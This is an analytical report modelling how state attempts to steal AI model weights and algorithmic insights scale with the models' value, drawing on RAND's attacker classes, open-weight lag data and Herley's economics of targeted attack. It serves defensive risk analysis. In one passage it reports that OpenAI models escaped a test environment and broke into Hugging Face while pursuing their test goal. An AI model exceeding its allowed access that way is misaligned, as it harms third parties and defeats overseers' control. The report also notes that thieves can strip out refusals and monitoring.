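# How State Efforts to Steal AI Models Grow with the Models' Strategic Value

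## What is being measured when a state's targeting of AI models is modelled?

State theft of AI models is the covert acquisition, by a government or people working for one, of the assets a company needs to build or run an advanced AI system. Analysts usually estimate its likelihood as they do for other rare and damaging events, by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt works. Many such estimates hold the number of attempts at a historical level, even though a government chooses its targets and can be expected to try more often, and harder, as the models become worth more to it. Modelling that growth requires care in defining what a thief can take and which number should grow.

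### What a thief can take

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, concentrates on them because they condense all the computing power, data and methods that went into training. The study cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is the model's structure before training, and the weights may reveal it. The study put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The weights file is terabytes in size, which gives the developer some chance of noticing the theft while the file is being transferred.

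Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models, held in code, documents and people's heads. They are not bulky like model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to the study of weights, point out that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call. A thief needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen insight, but can then apply it to one model after another. Insights also sit in places that people don't think of as secure storage, such as workplace messages. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #192* that in October 2026 security testers got into the internal Slack messages of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, through flaws in third-party products.

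Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of its abilities without taking its weights. It requires accounts and a great many queries, but no break-in. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based AI firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused operators it linked to Alibaba of distillation involving more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly three million a day from over 3,500 accounts.

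The unit of counting matters because three million queries in a day are one day of a single campaign and shouldn't be counted as three million attempts at theft. The accused are also companies, which may distil a rival's model for commercial reasons without any government asking them to. Sources also differ on whether to count distillation. RAND's 2024 catalogue of 38 attack vectors (ways of getting at the weights) includes it, so anyone who combines a rate from one source with a success probability from another has to check that both cover the same kind of attack.

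### Four quantities

The attack rate, λ, is the number of serious attempts a year against one developer. Effort, e, is the money, staff and scarce tools that the attacker puts into one target. The success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt gets the attacker what it sought. Value to the attacker, V, is what the attacker believes it gains by having the stolen asset, compared with its next best alternative.

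People often confuse the number of attacks, the effort behind each one, and their chance of success. "Attacks on AI companies are getting worse" could refer to an increase in any of the three. If a state gives up ten phishing campaigns a year against a developer and spends the same money on placing one recruit inside it, the attack rate λ falls by nine tenths and the effort per attempt e rises steeply. Judged by a count of incidents, the developer would appear to be under less pressure, though the danger to its weights may well have grown. When the question is how hard a state is trying, it therefore helps to speak of targeting intensity, meaning the attack rate together with the effort per attempt.

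The four quantities affect each other mostly in one direction. A higher V gives the state more reason to attack, which raises λ and e. More effort then raises p, while the developer's defences lower it. V is also a belief, so a government will attack a model it overrates as hard as one that is really that valuable, and will leave an important model alone until it notices the model's importance.

### The yearly chance of compromise

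Suppose that serious attempts arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average of λ a year, and that each succeeds with probability p. Successful attempts then also arrive at random, at an average of λp a year. For events of this kind (statisticians speak of a Poisson process) the chance that a year passes without any is exp(−λp). The chance of at least one theft in the year is therefore

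P = 1 − exp(−λp)

Suppose a developer faces one serious attempt every two years (λ = 0.5), and each attempt has a one-in-twenty chance of success (p = 0.05). Then λp = 0.025, and the chance of at least one theft in a year is P = 1 − exp(−0.025) = 0.0247, or about 2.5%. P is close to λp when λp is small, but falls further below it as λp grows. At λp = 1, P is 63%.

Only the product enters the formula. Five attempts a year at half a per cent each give the same 2.5%, and so does one attempt in twenty years with an even chance of success. A developer would prepare very differently for those attackers, so it is better to keep them apart and add them up. With several classes of attack, numbered i,

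P = 1 − exp(−Σ λᵢpᵢ)

As another illustration, suppose criminal groups make four attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, and ordinary state operations have the same frequency and chance of success as in the worked case. Suppose also that a state's top-priority operation comes once in twenty years, with a 40% chance of success. The three contribute 0.02, 0.025 and 0.02 to the sum, respectively, so P is 6.3%. The top-priority operation adds as much risk as the criminal attempts, which are eighty times as frequent. An analyst who left it out because nobody had ever seen one would understate the total by nearly a third.

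The formula's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. A failed attempt teaches the attacker something and may alert the developer. States build reusable tools, as RAND notes, so a single undisclosed software flaw could give a state access to several developers' systems in the same month. Such linked attempts need not change the average number of thefts, but they cluster them, so more years have none and an occasional year has several.

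### Why last decade's rate misleads

The formula uses a single value of λ for one year. Over several years, the yearly products are added together, so the total depends heavily on whether λ changes. For the developer in the worked case, with p fixed at 0.05, we can compare five years of constant λ with five years of doubling λ. The doubling is only illustrative, since how the attack rate depends on capability is a separate question.

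| Illustrative assumption | Attempts a year, years 1 to 5 | Chance of theft in year 5 | Chance over all five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 0.5 each year | 2.5% | 12% |
| Rate doubles yearly | 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 33% | 54% |

Both rows start from the same year, so a forecaster who looked only at that year could not tell them apart. More data does not help if the forecaster keeps averaging it. In the doubling case, the average rate at the end of year five is 3.1 attempts a year, while the current rate is 8 and the next year's would be 16. A longer record normally makes an estimate of a rate more reliable, but here it makes the estimate worse, because older years with fewer attempts pull the average down further.

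The asset has probably been changing at about this speed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, while the computing power used to train frontier models (the most capable of their time) grows roughly fivefold, so effective compute has grown more than tenfold a year. Effective compute is an input, not a measure of what a state would gain from a theft. Still, its growth means that the models behind any historical rate were much weaker than those now on developers' servers.

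Holding p fixed is no safer than holding λ fixed. If rising effort had doubled p to 0.10 by year five, the chance of theft in that year would be 55% instead of 33%. If better defences had halved it to 0.025, the chance would be 18%. A forecast of theft therefore has to account for changes in the rate, the effort and the defence, and a single historical frequency does not show how any of them is changing.

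### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of defence

The standard terms for effort come from the two RAND studies. They sort attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and match each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to withstand it. The figures for each class are upper limits, so an operation belongs to a class if it is roughly comparable to the description or less capable.

| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Matching defence |
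|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate; insider | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100, in varied professions | A year | $10 million | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
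| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

Insiders are an exception within OC3 because they start with access, though they have far less money and skill than a syndicate. The wording in the last column grows more cautious towards the bottom, and even a developer at SL5 should not set p to zero against an OC5 operation.

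The classes describe operations, not countries. One intelligence service can run a low-budget, untargeted campaign and a year-long operation against a single company at the same time, so the sum in the formula should run over classes of operation. A state can therefore respond to a more valuable model either by running more operations of the same class or by using a higher class of operation against it.

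Both studies assess what an attacker of a given class could do, but not how likely such an attacker is to try. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what it would take for an organisation to protect a given insight against an adversary of a given capability, and leave the organisation to judge which adversaries to expect. In the 2024 study, experts scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for the likelihood that a single operation of a given class could carry it out. RAND warns that the total likelihood is higher where many attempts are likely. The scores are therefore evidence about p but not about λ.

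The scores need to be read with care even as a guide to p. The imagined victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences, and an attack counted as successful if it directly helped the thief towards the weights, even if the theft would need further steps. The chance of a complete theft from a well-defended developer could therefore be much lower than a high score suggests. The experts also agreed less about OC4 and OC5, the two classes that matter most for states, than about the lower classes.

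The one frequency in the studies is that the top cyber-capable nations can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. That is a state's capacity across all its targets, including ministries, arms makers and telephone companies, not its attack rate against an AI developer. If such a state runs exactly 100 operations a year, the λ of 0.5 in the worked case amounts to one operation in 200. The state could target that developer ten times as often and still direct only one in 20 of its operations there.

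### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a frontier developer's weights as of December 2025. None appears to have come to light between then and late November 2026, though several incidents in that period could be mistaken for one at a glance.

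In July 2026, a set of OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts openly available models and datasets. The models had escaped a test environment and were pursuing their test goal, Satter (2026) reported in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. The case is useful evidence of what automated attackers can do, but it did not involve a state stealing weights.

Thieves probably obtained some model weights in the October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies and does not develop frontier models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported two intrusions. He attributed the earlier one to a well-known criminal group with financial motives, and listed datasets and "other AI-related data" among the losses in the later one. According to the business outlet Inc.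 Russia, the company's statement of 9 November listed model weights among the compromised data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, mentioned partly built models. The stolen weights were perhaps from versions that customers had adapted for their own use. No public evidence ties a state to the breaches.

RAND also counts at least one older case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model reported in January 2024. These leaks made the weights public, whereas a state that had stolen a model would want to keep the weights to itself and would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

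Under the formula, the empty record should give a developer little comfort. If, for example, five frontier developers had each faced the worked case's 2.5% yearly risk for three years, the chance of no theft at any of them would be exp(−0.375), or 69%. With λp four times as high, it would still be 22%. These are the chances of an empty record only if every theft becomes known. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

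## What is a stolen AI model worth to a state?

The value of a stolen AI model to the government that steals it, V, is what the government gains over the best substitute it could have had without the theft. It could have downloaded a free model, trained its own, or copied some of a rival model's abilities by distillation. V therefore depends on what the stolen model can do, how far ahead of these substitutes it is, and how long it stays ahead.

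### The value formula

The easiest substitute to obtain is an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. A thief who takes a frontier model today has an advantage over users of open weights until an open-weight model catches up with the stolen one. If that takes g months, the value of the theft is roughly

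V = B × (g/12) × u

where B is what a year of frontier access would be worth to the state, over and above the substitute, and u is the share of that benefit the state can actually use.

Suppose, for illustration, that frontier access is worth $10 billion a year to a state, that the best substitute is 4 months behind, and that the state can use half of the benefit. Then V = $10 billion × 4/12 × 0.5, or about $1.7 billion. If the substitute were 12 months behind, the same stolen model would be worth $5 billion.

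| Illustrative case | B ($ billion a year) | Gap g (months) | Usable share u | V ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Substitute a year behind | 10 | 12 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Frontier access worth twice as much, gap half as long | 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Theft three months before release | 10 | 7 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Thief short of computing power | 10 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the third row, the value of frontier access has doubled but V is unchanged, because open-weight models are now closer to the frontier. A forecaster who looked only at capability would wrongly predict that the incentive to steal had doubled.

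The formula simplifies by holding B constant until the substitute catches up. A model that is twelve months ahead probably provides more benefit per month than one that is four months ahead, and its lead shrinks as open-weight models improve. If each month of lead adds the same amount to the yearly benefit, and the lead shrinks steadily to zero, V grows with the square of the gap. Tripling the gap would then multiply V by nine instead of three, and the 12-month case would be worth $15 billion. The formula is therefore more likely to understate than to overstate how steeply V rises with the gap.

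Obsolescence enters through g. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Nevo, a co-author of RAND's study of model weights, addressed the objection that the next generation soon overtakes a stolen model. He thought this mattered if states were competing to have the most capable models, though a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be. It mattered much less if the thief wanted to do something terrible that the stolen model already made possible. A gain of years is hard to reconcile with the lags that researchers measured in 2026, at least for a state that can run open-weight models. Even a state with very few chips would not have to wait long for a comparable model, since a 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier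 performance within a year.

A short gap to open weights makes each stolen model worth less, but a state also has to replace the model sooner to keep its lead. A low V per model therefore does not necessarily mean few attempts. In the base case, a state that wanted to stay ahead of open weights all year would need a new model every four months, which would take three thefts or one intrusion that nobody discovers.

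### How far behind is the best substitute?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, of how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. It puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. A thief would compare the stolen model with Kimi, the better of the two, and a 93-day gap gives a V of about $1.3 billion if the other illustrative figures stay the same.

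Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a stricter statistical method for January to May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. It rose to six months when they required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, so the choice of test alone can change V by half.

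All such figures probably understate what a state would gain from a theft. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction to a four-month lag would bring V close to $3.3 billion. But according to the same analysis, outside companies that host open-weight models may also run them below their best, which makes the models look further behind than they are.

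The gap also differs by use, and states care about cyber operations. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it six to seven months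 behind the closed frontier. A state interested mainly in cyber operations should therefore value a theft more than one that wants a general assistant for its ministries.

These studies measure how long open-weight models took to match past frontier models, but V depends on how long open-weight models will take to match a model stolen today. These times can differ considerably after a sudden advance. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI said that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

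The gap may also widen soon. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a projection in November 2026 that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, could fall as much as nine months behind as the United States restricts rented computing power and American developers block distillation. That projection is hard to reconcile with the 93-day gap Raschka reported a few weeks later, unless the restrictions take time to affect released models.

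If the projection is right, blocking distillation raises the value of stealing the weights. Distillation is a substitute for theft that carries less risk than a break-in, and it helps keep open-weight models close to the frontier, so blocking it lengthens the gap. If the gap is nine months instead of the base case's four, V rises from $1.7 billion to $3.75 billion. Chip restrictions also lengthen the gap, but they reduce what a thief can do with a stolen model. With a nine-month gap, the usable share would have to fall from 0.5 to less than 0.22 for V to end up below its starting point.

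It is unclear how well distillation works as a substitute. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much capability a campaign yields, and that the yield probably depends on which ability the copying lab wants and how well it can use the data.

### Where the benefit comes from

The most obvious gain is avoiding the cost of training a model. Nevo told Rodriguez that a thief saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more when talent and infrastructure are included. Published training costs leave out much of that spending. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's hardware spending at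 well over $500 million.

The training cost that a state saves by stealing a model sets a ceiling on V. It should not be added to B, because the state gets the same use from the model whether it trains or steals it. If the state in the base case could produce an equally good model immediately for $500 million, the theft would be worth at most $500 million to it, not $1.7 billion. In practice, training takes months and needs chips that some governments cannot buy at any price, and for them the ceiling hardly matters.

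Military and intelligence use is probably the largest part of B, and the hardest to estimate. Just Security cites dozens of contracts in which the People's Liberation Army bought systems built on DeepSeek's models. These contracts show that Chinese demand exists, but also that the army can already meet part of it with Chinese models, so a stolen model is worth only what it would do better. A few months' progress may add little for summarising intercepted messages, but it might add a great deal for finding unknown flaws in an adversary's software, because the side with the better model can find flaws that the other side's model misses.

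A thief also escapes the developer's control. Developers can monitor how customers use a closed model, block accounts and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief running a private copy avoids the monitoring and blocking and, as Nevo noted, can train the refusals away. But open-weight models offer the same freedom without a break-in, and AISI reported that safeguards barely impeded its tests of them. They are also cheaper to run. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at list prices. Freedom from safeguards therefore adds to V only for abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

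After a model's release, a state can also use it through ordinary or disguised accounts instead of stealing it. This is enough for many purposes, though an intelligence service is unlikely to want to send its secrets to an American company's servers. Before release, the state doesn't have this option, and a model stolen then also has a longer lead over open-weight models. In the table's fourth row, three extra months of lead raise V from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion. Epoch AI observes that leading developers do not always release their most capable models, so the measured lag between public models is weak evidence of how far ahead an unreleased model is.

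Faster AI research could be worth more than the formula implies, because the benefit outlasts the model's lead. Suppose, for illustration, that a stolen model doubles the pace of a state's AI research for four months. The state does eight months' work in that time and keeps the extra four months of progress after open-weight models catch up with the stolen one. If it can then train better models of its own, it may depend less on the next theft. But doubling is an optimistic assumption for a country short of chips, because researchers need computing power both to run the model that suggests ideas and to test them.

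A state therefore has good reason not to steal the weights of an ordinary released model. It can rent the same model, or download an equally capable one within months. It would struggle to recover the cost of the theft by selling access, because the developer has more chips and can run the model more cheaply. Discovery would also bring diplomatic trouble and tighter security at every developer. The incentive to steal is much stronger for an unreleased model, particularly one with a sudden advance in cyber operations or AI research that rivals cannot soon repeat. That incentive is probably concentrated on a few models and a few months around their completion, a pattern hidden by an average value for "a frontier model".

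### Are stolen weights as hard to absorb as stolen designs?

So far the usable share has been an assumption. The best-known argument that thieves can use very little of what they steal concerns military technology. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019), Gilli and Gilli argue that a rising state trying to catch up gains more from imitation than from innovation only if it can fairly easily acquire the means of using foreign know-how, and if that know-how spreads fairly quickly. In their view, the growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet.

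The Gillis' first condition is absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and accumulated knowledge that a country needs before it can use what it has obtained. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has about 300,000 today, and a tiny error in any of them can cause it to fail. Their clearest example is the Soviet attempt to copy the quiet propellers of American submarines. A spy ring supplied information on how to make them, but production required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviet Union had.

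The second condition fails because much of the know-how is tacit, meaning people acquire it through experience and cannot fully write it down. In Gady's (2019) interview *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli added that stolen designs may be out of date, may omit details and may not show how the parts fit together. He said that China had invested more than $20 billion in aircraft engines over a decade and that its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

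Two objections apply even to weapons. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) replied that much of the military technology that spreads is far easier to master than a stealth fighter. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), a report by the American research organisation MITRE, attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, though it agrees that advanced systems are difficult to copy. Theft can evidently be worth a great deal even to a state that never catches up with the leader.

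A more direct reply for AI is that stolen weights run as copied. A thief with an aircraft's blueprint must still build the aircraft, whereas a model's weights are the finished product, and every copy is identical to the original. The Gillis quote the former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Training a model in effect writes down the results of a great deal of skill that the developer's staff could never fully explain. Those results are stored in one very large file, which a thief can use without understanding the numbers in it.

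Open-weight models test this reply. Companies and government institutes around the world run models that they did not train and could not have trained, and AISI's results show that these users can get near-frontier performance. But they have advantages that a thief lacks. The developer publishes the architecture and instructions, and often the software for running the model, and thousands of other users find the mistakes. Even with this help, some hosts may run the models below their best, as the LessWrong analysis warns. A thief would have to work out more for itself, perhaps for a model designed around chips it does not own. Nevo called the missing pieces "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. That seems right for a country with laboratories like DeepSeek's or Moonshot's, but a country without such engineers could use up much of a four-month lead working them out.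 Two months spent getting the model to work would halve V in the base case.

The Gillis' argument regains some force once the model is running, because their point about fitting parts together applies as much to a language model inside an air-defence network or an intelligence service's databases as to an engine inside an aircraft. The weights also give the thief this year's model but little of the ability to make next year's. The reply to their argument therefore holds if a state wants to use the model immediately, but not if it wants to catch up.

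Computing power is the more serious limit on immediate use. The United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China had 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 cited by Just Security. A small team of hackers could use a stolen model effectively with a modest number of chips. Serving a whole army or running thousands of copies as AI researchers would take far more, and those chips could not also be used to train the state's own models. The same state's usable share might therefore be close to 1 for a narrow intelligence task and close to 0.1 for a research programme.

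### Weights or algorithmic insights?

Algorithmic insights fit the Gillis' argument much better than weights do, because insights are worth little to a thief who cannot train large models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who had stolen the method before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have made every model they trained afterwards far more useful.

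An insight's value is limited by its shelf life, the time until it becomes outdated or someone else discovers it, whereas a stolen model loses value when open-weight models overtake it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that an insight's shelf life can range from weeks to years. A rough estimate of its value is the yearly saving multiplied by the shelf life in years and by the share of the insight that the thief can absorb. Suppose a state spends $2 billion a year on training and steals techniques that halve the computing power it needs for the same result, saving $1 billion a year. If the techniques stay exclusive for two years and the state can absorb half of them, they are worth $1 billion, which is less than the stolen model in the base case but of the same order of magnitude. If someone publishes them after a month, they are worth about $42 million.

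Stealing a model's weights overlaps somewhat with stealing the insights used to train it, since weights can reveal some of those techniques, but the two suit different states. A state with strong laboratories and plenty of computing power may gain more from insights, because it can absorb them and already has models near the frontier. A state with a few thousand chips and no frontier laboratory could run a stolen model for its intelligence service, but it can do little with a training method except sell it to someone better equipped.

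## When does an attacker single out one target instead of attacking many?

A valuable model gives a state a reason to steal it, but most attacks on the internet are not aimed at a specific target. Spam and automated break-ins hit AI companies along with everyone else, whatever their models are worth. Linking the attack rate λ to V therefore requires knowing when an attacker will pick out one company and spend money on it alone. Research on the economics of computer crime explains when criminals do this, and much of the explanation also applies to states.

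### Herley's two attackers

In 2010 the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compared two imaginary attackers with the same budget. Carl uses scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many targets they reach. Klara uses targeted attacks, which need separate effort for each target, such as studying one person's life in order to write a convincing message. If N is the number of targets, their costs behave differently as N doubles:

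Carl (scalable): Cₛ(2N) < 2Cₛ(N)

Klara (targeted): Cₙ(2N) = 2Cₙ(N)

The reward has the same form for both:

R(N) = N × Y × V̄

The yield, Y, is the share of attacks that succeed, or the success probability p. V̄ is the average value the attacker extracts from each success. Profit is reward minus cost. Carl's reward grows in proportion to the number of targets, N, while his cost grows more slowly, so he gains by adding targets. "In that case, you attack everyone as often as possible," Herley said in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

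Klara cannot compete on numbers. In one documented spam campaign, 350 million emails brought in $2,800. If that sum just covered Carl's costs, and Klara spends an hour at the minimum wage on each target, the same money buys her 386 attacks. Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many people. To match his reward, Klara needs

Yₙ/Yₛ ≥ (Nₛ/Nₙ) × (V̄ₛ/V̄ₙ)

An attacker who singles out targets reaches fewer of them than one who attacks many. She can make up for this with a higher yield (the share of targets she successfully attacks), more valuable victims, or both. If the mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many targets, but her victims are worth 1,000 times as much as his on average, she needs ten times his yield to match his total gain.

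A higher success rate rarely justifies targeting by itself. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a personalised one. That 4.5-fold improvement does little to offset reaching 10,000 times fewer people. Carl's mass attacks also flood the market with stolen passwords and hijacked computers, which lowers the price Klara can get for the same things.

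Klara therefore has to find victims worth far more than the average. She needs much of the value to be concentrated in a few targets, and she needs to be able to tell which ones they are. Suppose, for example, that a spy service has $10 million to spend, and that the secrets of 100,000 companies are together worth $10 billion to it. It can run a mass campaign against all of them, with a 0.1% chance of success at each, or spend $1 million on each of ten companies, with a 5% chance at each.

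| Illustrative spread of value | Expected gain from the mass campaign | Expected gain from ten targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at all companies | $10 million | $50,000 |
| Half of it at ten companies the service can identify | $10 million | $250 million |
| Half of it at ten companies the service cannot identify | $10 million | $50,000 |

The mass campaign breaks even in every row because it reaches every company, though in practice the ten richest targets would probably have better defences than the rest. Targeting is profitable only in the middle row. When the service can't identify the ten companies, it has to choose at random, so concentration doesn't help.

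### Finding rare targets in a large population

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out how hard it is to find the right victims. He calls a target viable if attacking it brings a net gain G. An attack on any other target wastes its cost, C. If a share d of all targets is viable, attacking everyone is profitable only when

d > C/(G + C)

If one target in a hundred is viable, attacking all of them is profitable only if the gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of an attack. Otherwise the attacker must choose targets by outward signs of viability, such as a person's job or address, and these signs are never perfect.

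As viable targets become rarer, the attacker's successes fall more than proportionally. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times the cost of an attack, and the attacker can tell a viable target from a non-viable one 90% of the time. When one target in ten is viable, an attacker who maximizes profit finds 82% of the viable ones. When only one in a hundred is viable, he finds 34%, so a tenfold drop in viable targets cuts the number of successes by a factor of 24. The attacker also learns which signs to trust from past successes, which are few when viable targets are rare.

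Herley shows in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that if an attacker needs a share T of his attacks to succeed, and only a small share d of possible targets is viable, the signs he uses to choose targets must be at least T/d times as common among viable targets as among the others. If one target in 10,000 is viable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the signs must be at least 500 times as common. Wealth alone is not a good enough sign, because knowing who the richest people in the world are doesn't make them easy to rob.

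### Contact and the decision to act

Herley's models explain which targets an attacker should choose, but not how many attempts a given target should expect in a year. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method that companies use to estimate cyber risk in numbers, has a place for both. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, an industry standard for the method, splits the frequency of attack into two factors. In this report's terms,

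λ = contact frequency × probability of action

Contact frequency is how often an attacker comes across the asset in a given period. Contact may be random, as when a scanning program finds a server by chance; regular, as when a cleaner passes the same desk every evening; or intentional, when the attacker seeks out a specific target. ISACA's *Evidence-Based Prioritization of Cybersecurity Threats* defines contact more loosely as the likelihood of coming to the attacker's attention, which is the more useful meaning for intelligence services.

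The probability of action is the chance that the attacker goes ahead once contact has occurred. For rational attackers, the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) derives this probability from the value, effort and risk that they perceive. V therefore affects the attack rate here through the attacker's belief about it.

Suppose an intelligence service reviews its possible targets four times a year and orders an attempt against a certain developer after one review in eight. Then λ = 4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the rate in the earlier worked case. If a better model raises the chance that a review leads to an attempt to one in four, λ doubles to 1. However valuable the model becomes, λ cannot exceed 4 unless the service reviews its targets more often or orders several attempts at once.

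The split is less clear for a state than for a burglar, because an intelligence service that seeks out a developer has already chosen its target. Its contact frequency therefore depends on value too. The Open Group's standard also assumes that the risk factors are independent of one another, but a state's λ and p both tend to rise with V.

### How well do frontier developers fit?

Frontier developers meet Klara's two conditions unusually well. Value is concentrated because weights are worth little or nothing to a thief unless they are better than open-weight models. Many companies train or adapt models, but the very few that are ahead of the best open-weight models hold nearly all the value.

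Much of that value is also visible. Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute publish comparisons of leading models, so a foreign service can see who is ahead without spying. A criminal looking for one viable victim among 10,000 strangers has no comparable information. A company that tops such rankings is in nearly permanent contact with attackers, in ISACA's sense of the term, so a rise in its attack rate must come mostly from attackers deciding to act more often.

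A single operation can easily be worth its cost. Suppose an OC4 operation costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of obtaining the weights, which are worth $1.7 billion in the earlier base case. Its expected gain would be about $83 million, and it would break even with only a 0.6% chance of success.

But the rankings don't show which developer has the weakest security, so the state still has to guess p. They also cover mainly released models, and unreleased ones are probably worth more to a thief. A sensible intelligence service would therefore target the company rather than a particular model, since a developer that led last year is likely to have something better on its servers now. Its attempts may begin before the model it wants exists, and could continue in months when the company has no lead. The attack rate would follow what the state expects the developer to build, and only loosely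 track the measured value of its current models.

### Where the criminal model fails for states

Herley restricts his argument to attackers who want money, and doesn't say which targets are most at risk from other attackers. Criminals often find it easier to break in than to get paid. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a password thief needs accomplices to move the money out of reach, and stolen credentials reportedly sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. A criminal who stole model weights would similarly struggle to find a buyer who could be trusted to keep quiet. A state can run the model itself, so some targets are worth attacking for a state but for hardly anyone else.

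Herley's condition that the expected gain must exceed the cost still applies to a state that does not need a cash profit. He notes that an attacker with infinite resources who placed infinite value on each viable target would attack everyone, but no government is in that position. People who are attacking an AI developer cannot attack a foreign ministry at the same time, so the state's cost is whatever else they could have obtained. This is harder to estimate than a criminal's expenses.

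Patience makes a bigger difference. Herley describes an attacker who starts with $10,000, pays $20 per attack and succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. His attacks may be profitable on average, but he has a 60% chance of running out of money before his first success. He also can't tell bad luck from a bad plan, so he does better to stick to the safest prospects. A state can keep trying for much longer. At a 5% chance of success per attempt, 20 attempts would all fail 36% of the time, and a government that badly wanted the model could accept that. It can also place a recruit in a company years before he is useful. A few failures or a quiet year are therefore weak evidence that a state has lost interest.

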